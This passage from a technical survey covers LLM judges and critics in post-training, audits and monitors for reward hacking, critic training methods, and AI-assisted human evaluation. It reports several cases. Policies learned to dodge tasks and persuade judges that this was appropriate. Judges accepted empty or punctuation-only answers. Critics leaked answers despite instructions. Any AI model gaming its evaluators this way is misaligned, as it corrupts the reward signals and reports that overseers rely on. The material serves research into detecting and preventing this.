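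Whether a judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict may also matter. Huang and colleagues found that xVerify, a family of judges that give a verdict without reasoning first, accepted at most about 1 per cent of the adversarial answers in their main categories. When they trained a policy against one of these judges, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout. They suggest that written reasoning gives an adversarial answer more opportunity to mislead the judge. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, reasoning combined with a majority vote over five verdicts lowered the 72B judge's acceptance of empty responses from 66.8 to 50.9 per cent but raised the 7B judge's from 12.6 to 40.4 per cent.

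In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning judges seemed to succeed as rewards but failed in a deeper way. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen judges to imitate it, some with reasoning and some without. The two kinds agreed with the gold judge almost equally well on fixed answers, but behaved very differently as rewards. Policies trained with non-reasoning judges showed the familiar rise and fall in gold score, while those trained with reasoning judges reached very high gold scores.

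The researchers read the answers and found that these policies had learned to avoid the task and persuade the judge that doing so was appropriate. This strategy fooled the gold judge, although its prompt already contained a rule against manipulative answers. It also fooled GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark, where an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy won about 90 per cent of creative writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

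A stronger judge is therefore not a reliable measure of the truth. If its score falls while the training judge's score rises, something has probably gone wrong. As Yang and colleagues note, a constant bias in either judge cannot cause this. But if both scores rise, the policy may have improved, or it may have learned to produce outputs that both judges overrate. Telling these cases apart requires evidence from outside the judges, such as a fixed check or careful human reading.

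### Audits before training and alarms during it

Developers can use exposure to audit a judge before they train against it. They need a list of suspicious patterns, the judge's verdicts on each, and a few thousand answers from the starting policy. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 answers, equal to about 5 per cent of those in one training run. The audit shows which flaw to fix first and can rule out some judges. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 model, accepted a single punctuation mark as the answer to 85 per cent of the problems but rejected nearly everything else on the list.

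Blocking patterns one at a time is not enough. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern the policy had exploited first, and the policy exploited another one only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 steps later in the other. An audit also can't cover patterns missing from its list, and propensities change during training.

Some warning signs appear only during training. Mahmoud and colleagues have the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compute how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to do what the rubric describes. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing around when the panel's score peaked, while the training reward kept rising to the end. A developer could use this as a signal to stop training, without running a panel. But the gap measures how well the policy has absorbed the rubric,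 so it would not reveal that the rubric rewards the wrong things.

Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads training logs and compares early answers with late ones. It found the start of hacking in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that looked at each training step in isolation missed it in three.

### Critiques without a score

All of these policies learned from numbers. It is less clear whether a policy can exploit a critic when training uses only the critic's text. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that removing the reward model does not prevent overoptimization. It studied methods that train a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and found that Gao and colleagues' formula also describes how the policy's win rate changes with its distance from the starting model. But these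 methods still use data on which answer was preferred, which a critique may not include, so the finding may not apply to training on text alone.

The effect of training probably depends on whether the method selects answers by the critic's approval. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization and Experiential Learning imitate a teacher that is given the feedback. They copy the critic's mistakes, but their objectives don't favour answers because the critic rates them highly. A feedback-conditional policy does favour such answers, because it generates answers that should earn praise and then trains on them again.

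Bayes' rule gives a rough estimate of how fast an empty phrase that the critic always praises would spread. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 30 per cent of the policy's answers are correct and the critic praises 90 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. If the empty phrase starts as 0.1 per cent of answers, the first round multiplies its share by about 2.4. But its share relative to that of the correct answers grows by only 11 per cent per round. It would need about 54 rounds to become as common as the correct answers, so an experiment with a few rounds would hardly show the problem.

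Neither Lyu and colleagues nor the rubric studies trained a policy on critiques alone, so their results leave the question open. Wang and colleagues' setup could be adapted to test it. The critic would write critiques praising a planted feature, the policy would learn from those critiques without any score, and the hidden rubric score would show whether the answers got worse as the feature spread.

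## Checking and training critics by what happens next

A critique is hard to check as a whole because it usually makes several claims at once. Suppose that a software agent has to repair a calendar program that rejects 29 February. The agent is about to rewrite the function that reads dates, and a critic comments:

> This is a poor move. The agent will probably run out of turns, because it does not know which test fails. It should run the tests first.

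The comment contains a verdict (the move is poor), a forecast (the agent will run out of turns), a diagnosis (the agent does not know which test fails) and advice (run the tests). Any of these can be right while the others are wrong, so each needs to be checked separately.

### Four tests for one critique

A developer who can restart the agent from this position can test the verdict by comparing returns. Suppose the agent succeeds in 12 of 40 runs when it makes the rewrite, and in 24 of another 40 when it makes other moves it might have chosen. The 30-point difference in success rate has a standard error of about 11 points, so the verdict is probably right.

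The same runs test the forecast. If the agent ran out of turns in 22 of the 40 runs after the rewrite, "probably" was about right. But the developer should also count how often the agent runs out of turns from other positions. If that happens about half the time, the critic could make the same forecast for every position without considering the move.

To test the diagnosis, the developer removes the alleged cause and changes nothing else. In this case, the developer could add the name of the failing test to the agent's records and still have it make the rewrite. Even if success rises from 30 to 55 per cent, the developer also needs to try a placebo, such as the name of a test that passes, because any added text might prompt the agent to think again.

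To check the advice, the developer has the agent run the tests first. Suppose the agent then succeeds in 65 per cent of 40 runs, compared with 45 per cent when the developer only tells it to reconsider and 30 per cent with the original move. Of the 35-point improvement over the original move, 15 points come from reconsidering and 20 from the advice.

| Part | Test | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
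| Verdict | Compare returns after this move and others | Two sets of runs | Better moves that nobody tried, and faults that the reward ignores |
| Forecast | Count how often it comes true | No new runs, but someone must classify how each run ended | Vague forecasts that fit almost any outcome |
| Diagnosis | Remove the alleged cause and rerun | A purpose-built change and a placebo | A real cause that is only one of several |
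| Advice | Follow it, and compare with a plain retry | Two more sets of runs | False reasons for good advice |

Checking critics by what happens next can miss a correct diagnosis, which matters in programming. If a program has two bugs and either one alone makes it fail, the program will still fail after the bug the critic named is fixed, even though the critic was right.

These tests take 240 runs for a single critique, but evaluating a critic as a whole can take just two runs per critique. With 400 critiques, each tested once with the advice and once without, a developer could estimate the average benefit of the advice with a standard error of at most 3.5 points.

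### Rewarding a critic for the revision

The test of advice is the easiest to automate, and several research groups have turned it into a reward. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, did this for critics of computer programs. In their method, CTRL, the critic $Q_\theta$ reads a problem $x$ and a solution $y'$ and writes a critique $c$. A fixed model $\pi$ then writes a revised solution $y$. The critic's training maximises

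$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim Q_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y'),\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, y', c)}\left[R(y)\right]$$

where $R(y)$ is 1 if the revision passes all the unit tests and 0 otherwise.

Training begins with imitation. A program runs the original solution, and the model writes a critique after seeing the test results. The critic learns to write the same critique without seeing the results. GRPO then samples several critiques of one solution and reinforces those that lead to revisions that pass the tests.

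The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of competition problems, with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in both roles. The columns for repaired and broken solutions give shares of all problems. The F1 score for verdicts combines precision and recall and is averaged over working and failing programs.

| Critic | Passing after revision (%) | Repaired (%) | Broken (%) | Verdicts (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
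| None | 7.88 | – | – | – |
| Untrained | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 | 61.2 |
| After imitation | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 | 68.6 |
| After GRPO | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 | 69.1 |

Imitation improved the critic's verdicts but not the final pass rate, because the revisions broke 38 per cent of the programs that had worked. GRPO improved the revisions but barely changed the verdicts. After this training, the critic did as well as an untrained critic that could read the test results.

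The critic also raised the pass rate of GPT-4o, a stronger model, from 20.6 to 23.0 per cent on CodeContests. On another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o scored higher with the untrained Qwen critic (35.4 per cent) than with the trained one (33.4 per cent).

### When the reward leaves the verdict behind

Xi, Huang and colleagues (*Critique-RL*, 2026) found that rewarding a critic only for the revised answer's score can make it too cautious. In their school mathematics experiments, the critic learned to protect right answers but corrected few wrong ones. Subtracting the original answer's score from the reward did not help, which makes sense because the critic can't influence the original answer.

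They also tried a reward of 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.2 for keeping a right one and 0 otherwise. This made the critic too eager. Suppose an answer has a 70 per cent chance of being right. If the critic asks for changes, the other model corrects a wrong answer 30 per cent of the time and spoils a right one 40 per cent of the time. Asking for changes then alters the expected accuracy by

$$0.3 \times 0.3 - 0.7 \times 0.4 = -0.19$$

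but it alters the expected reward by

$$0.3 \times 0.3 - 0.7 \times 0.4 \times 0.2 = +0.034$$

The reward therefore favours a request that makes answers worse on average.

Critique-RL trains the verdict first. The critic earns 1 whenever its verdict on the original answer agrees with a fixed check. In the next stage, it maximises

$$r_{\text{refine}} + 0.2\, r_{\text{dis}} - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

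where $r_{\text{refine}}$ is 1 if the revision is right, $r_{\text{dis}}$ is 1 if the verdict is right, and the last term keeps the critic close to its state after the first stage. The table compares this method with CTRL, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | MATH: revised answers (%) | MATH: verdicts (%) | GSM8K: revised answers (%) | GSM8K: verdicts (%) | AQuA: revised answers (%) | AQuA: verdicts (%) |
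|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 36.9 | – | 66.0 | – | 50.0 | – |
| CTRL | 46.1 | 69.3 | 70.6 | 76.7 | 53.5 | 62.2 |
| Critique-RL | 48.6 | 82.8 | 75.9 | 87.4 | 56.7 | 69.9 |

On MATH, a critic that called every answer wrong would give the right verdict 63.1 per cent of the time, so CTRL's 69.3 per cent is only slightly better. Critique-RL's verdicts are 13.5 points more accurate than CTRL's, but its revised answers are only 2.5 points more accurate.

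To measure the advice alone, Xi and colleagues let a fixed check decide which answers needed revision. Critique-RL then scored 53.3 per cent on MATH and CTRL scored 50.2 per cent, so the advice had improved as well.

### Training the critic and the policy together

CTRL and Critique-RL train a critic for a fixed model. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* trains both models in a method called Bilevel Natural Language Actor-Critic (Bi-NAC). The policy answers a question, the critic comments, and the policy answers again. The paper treats this as a problem with two levels, in which the critic should anticipate how the policy will adapt:

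$$\max_\phi\; U(\phi, \theta^*(\phi)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(\phi) = \arg\max_\theta L(\phi, \theta)$$

$\phi$ stands for the critic's parameters and $\theta$ for the policy's. Both $U$ and $L$ are the expected reward of the second answer. Since they are the same function, the two-level setup has the same best pair of models as ordinary joint training, and can only change how training reaches that pair.

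They do so through a penalty with weight $\lambda$. Leaving aside differences in the first answers, the critic's update weights a critique by

$$(1+\lambda)\, p_{\text{now}} - \lambda\, p_{\text{best}}$$

where $p_{\text{now}}$ is the chance that the current policy succeeds after reading the critique, and $p_{\text{best}}$ is the chance for a policy fully trained with this critic. Take $\lambda = 1$. A critique that raises the chance to 0.40 now and 0.70 after training gets a weight of 0.10. One with chances of 0.35 and 0.40 gets 0.30. The paper's stated aim is feedback that helps after the policy has adapted, but this update favours critiques that the policy can already use.

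On MATH-500, Bi-NAC scored 46.6 per cent using a policy and a critic with 1 billion parameters each, compared with 41.4 per cent for a 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. The difference has a standard error of about 3 points, so this test alone is not enough to conclude that Bi-NAC is better. But Bi-NAC also led by about 5 points on both a programming benchmark and a science benchmark. It took 16.5 hours to train, compared with 18.5 for the larger model.

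The next table shows which parts of the method contributed on MATH-500. The first-answer scores are calculated from the reported gains between answers. An LLM judge rated how usable the feedback was, from 1 to 5.

| What training changed | First answer (%) | Second answer (%) | Rating of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.8 | 35.4 | 2.1 |
| Policy only, with fixed generic feedback | 32.2 | 39.6 | 2.1 |
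| Critic only | 29.2 | 38.0 | 3.0 |
| Both, without the two-level penalty | 32.2 | 41.8 | 3.6 |
| Both, with the penalty | 35.2 | 46.6 | 4.2 |

The policy's first answers were no better than those of a model of the same size trained with plain GRPO, which scored 36.6 per cent. The advantage over the larger model therefore depends on a critique and a second attempt at test time. A single 1-billion-parameter model acting as both policy and critic scored 46.8 per cent, so the critic doesn't have to be a separate model.

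The table also shows roughly how noisy the scores are. The policy was untrained in two of the rows, yet the scores for its first answers differ by 3.4 points. Elsewhere, the paper reports 44.6 per cent for the same pair of models that scored 46.6 per cent in the table.

### Why a successful revision does not prove the critique

Suppose a policy succeeds on 25 per cent of retries without help. A true diagnosis raises that rate to 60 per cent, and a false one leaves it unchanged. If half of the critic's diagnoses are true, 29 per cent of the successful revisions follow a false diagnosis. A critic that states the answer might raise the success rate to 90 per cent, so a reward for successful revisions favours stating the answer over giving any diagnosis.

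In practice, much of the improvement comes from simply trying again. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) paired 13 open-weight models as students and teachers. A student had up to ten attempts at each problem, and a teacher commented after each failure. The table gives the average share of problems solved.

| Test | Retries without comments (%) | Student's own comments (%) | Best teacher for each student (%) |
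|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 43.9 | 48.6 | 60.5 |
| Competitive programming | 52.8 | 57.0 | 68.7 |
| Language puzzles | 12.0 | 12.6 | 21.6 |
| Grid puzzles | 18.2 | 26.9 | 33.2 |

In mathematics, retries alone raised the success rate by 20.7 points, more than half of the 36.9-point gain with the best teacher. Choosing the best teacher for each student after seeing the results also slightly inflates the figures in the last column. Differences between students explained at least 77 per cent of the variation in gains, and differences between teachers at most 12 per cent. A critic's reward can therefore depend more on which student receives the critique than on its content.

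Leaks are harder to measure. An LLM judge flagged at most 5 per cent of teachers' comments as giving the solution away. But a student that fails nine times reads nine comments, and at a 5 per cent rate, the chance of at least one leak would be 37 per cent. In a separate experiment with four Gemma models, giving the teachers the answers to the language puzzles raised the share solved from 19.5 to 46.3 per cent. Better explanations may account for some of this gain, but the low leak rate does not rule out that hints caused much of it.

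An explicit instruction may not stop a critic from leaking the answer. *DeepCritic* (2025) reports that one critic was told to stop at the first wrong step but often continued to the correct answer. The paper therefore marks that critic's revision results as biased.

In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) measured the quality of critiques separately from their usefulness in writing tasks. One judge rated each critique without seeing the revision, another rated how closely the revision followed the critique, and the benchmark's evaluator scored the improvement. Larger critics wrote higher-rated critiques, but the revising model followed them hardly any more closely, and its texts improved only a little more on average. Given the same critiques, larger revising models improved their texts much more.

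They also tried different critiques while keeping the first drafts and the revising model the same. Revising with a critique written for the draft raised its score by 2.78 points. The gain was 0.97 points with no critique, 1.01 with a generic critique, and 0.55 with a critique of a different text. About a third of the improvement therefore needed no critique, and the rest depended on the critique matching the draft.

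This control works only if the model has room to improve on the test. *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) trained models with relevant, irrelevant or generic critiques. On easy school mathematics, all three scored between 85.5 and 85.7 per cent, up from 85.3 before training, so the test could not have shown a difference even if the content of the critiques mattered.

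Kim and colleagues then trained a critic with a reward that covers the whole exchange. A language model judge is given the task, draft, critique and revision, and scores whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the revision follows the critique, and whether the weakness improves. Critiques from this critic produced the gain of 2.78 points, compared with 2.11 for a critic rewarded only for better revisions and 1.90 for one rewarded only for good critiques. A judge from another company chose the same best critique for 89.5 per cent of prompts, but the assessment of whether a weakness is real still depends on language models.

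### Checking one claim at a time

A critic has more reason to be truthful if its reward depends on a claim that something else can check. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, applied this idea to short biographies. The generator writes a biography, and the critic names one claim that it expects to be false. An external validator checks the claim against Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0. If it is true, the generator earns 1 and the critic 0. The two models play the game

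$$\max_{\pi_g} \min_{\pi_c}\; \mathbb{E}\left[R(s, a, c)\right]$$

where the generator $\pi_g$ writes the text $a$ for prompt $s$, the critic $\pi_c$ picks the claim $c$, and $R$ is 1 if the claim passes the check.

Suppose a biography contains 27 claims, three of them false. A critic that picks claims at random finds a false one 11 per cent of the time, so the generator earns 0.89 on average, which is the share of true claims. If the critic finds a false claim 40 per cent of the time, the generator earns 0.60. With a perfect critic, it would earn 0 until every error was gone. A biography with no errors earns 1 whichever critic is used, so a better critic increases the reward lost to errors without any additional checks.

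Wu and colleagues compared RLAC with a method that checks every claim and with a reward model that doesn't check claims. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that wrote eight-sentence biographies of 50 people.

| Method | True claims | False claims | Share true | Checks in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| Reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | – |
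| Check every claim | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC used 5.7 times fewer checks, though this count excludes the work of running and training the critic. The reduction is more impressive than the difference in accuracy, because RLAC's biographies contain fewer false claims but also fewer true ones.

The validator is essential. Late in training, about 60 per cent of the claims the critic named were true, so without validation the generator would often be penalised for correct statements. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's results with random ones, a 4-billion-parameter model ended up slightly less accurate than before training.

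Wu and colleagues also tried leaving the critic untrained. The smaller model's biographies then contained fewer false claims than under full RLAC (3.8 versus 4.8), but also fewer true ones (17.8 versus 21.6). They regard this as evasion, because the generator had learned to make fewer claims. A reader who cares mainly about avoiding errors might still prefer the shorter biographies.

For programming, the critic proposes a test case that it predicts the program will fail. RLAC ran 192,000 tests in training and averaged 53.2 per cent across the benchmarks, while a method that used prepared tests ran 7.86 million and averaged 52.3 per cent.

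The reward makes the critic better at finding false claims, but it doesn't cover diagnosis or advice. It also can't penalise a biography for leaving out something important, because the critic can name only claims in the text.

### Critiques as help for human evaluators

A person may have to check a claim when no program can. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), researchers at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries and found that the critiques helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) extended the idea to code with a model called CriticGPT. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues report in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

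Jain and colleagues found that dividing the work between an AI rater and people gave more accurate judgements than using either alone. The task was to decide whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The AI rater, which had a search engine, was right 87.7 per cent of the time, and the majority vote of several people was right 80.6 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI was right only 60.5 per cent. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

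The researchers then showed people different parts of the AI's work. Showing its explanation, verdict and confidence led people to rely on it too much. Showing only search results and quoted evidence raised overall accuracy to 91.3 per cent, which implies that people judged about 85 per cent of the doubtful sentences correctly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that a persuasive explanation may lead a rater to defer to the AI every time.

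As people gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading forms of help made them less accurate. A critique that helps a beginner may therefore need to change as the person improves. This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that critics work best when trained for a particular reader.

Another approach is to give people two opposing arguments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar topics in science and technology. About half of the participants started with a false belief. After they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a single AI adviser that could argue for either statement, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could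 easily be due to chance.

Debate clearly helped people to correct mistakes, but it did not make them reliable judges. Their accuracy was 57.6 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and the standard error was about 5 points with about 100 participants per experiment. Weighted votes among several people did better, rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately with debate than with a single adviser. The benefit was greatest for people who already accepted the scientific consensus.

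Debate helped less consistently when language models replaced the human judges. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, but that drop was not statistically significant.
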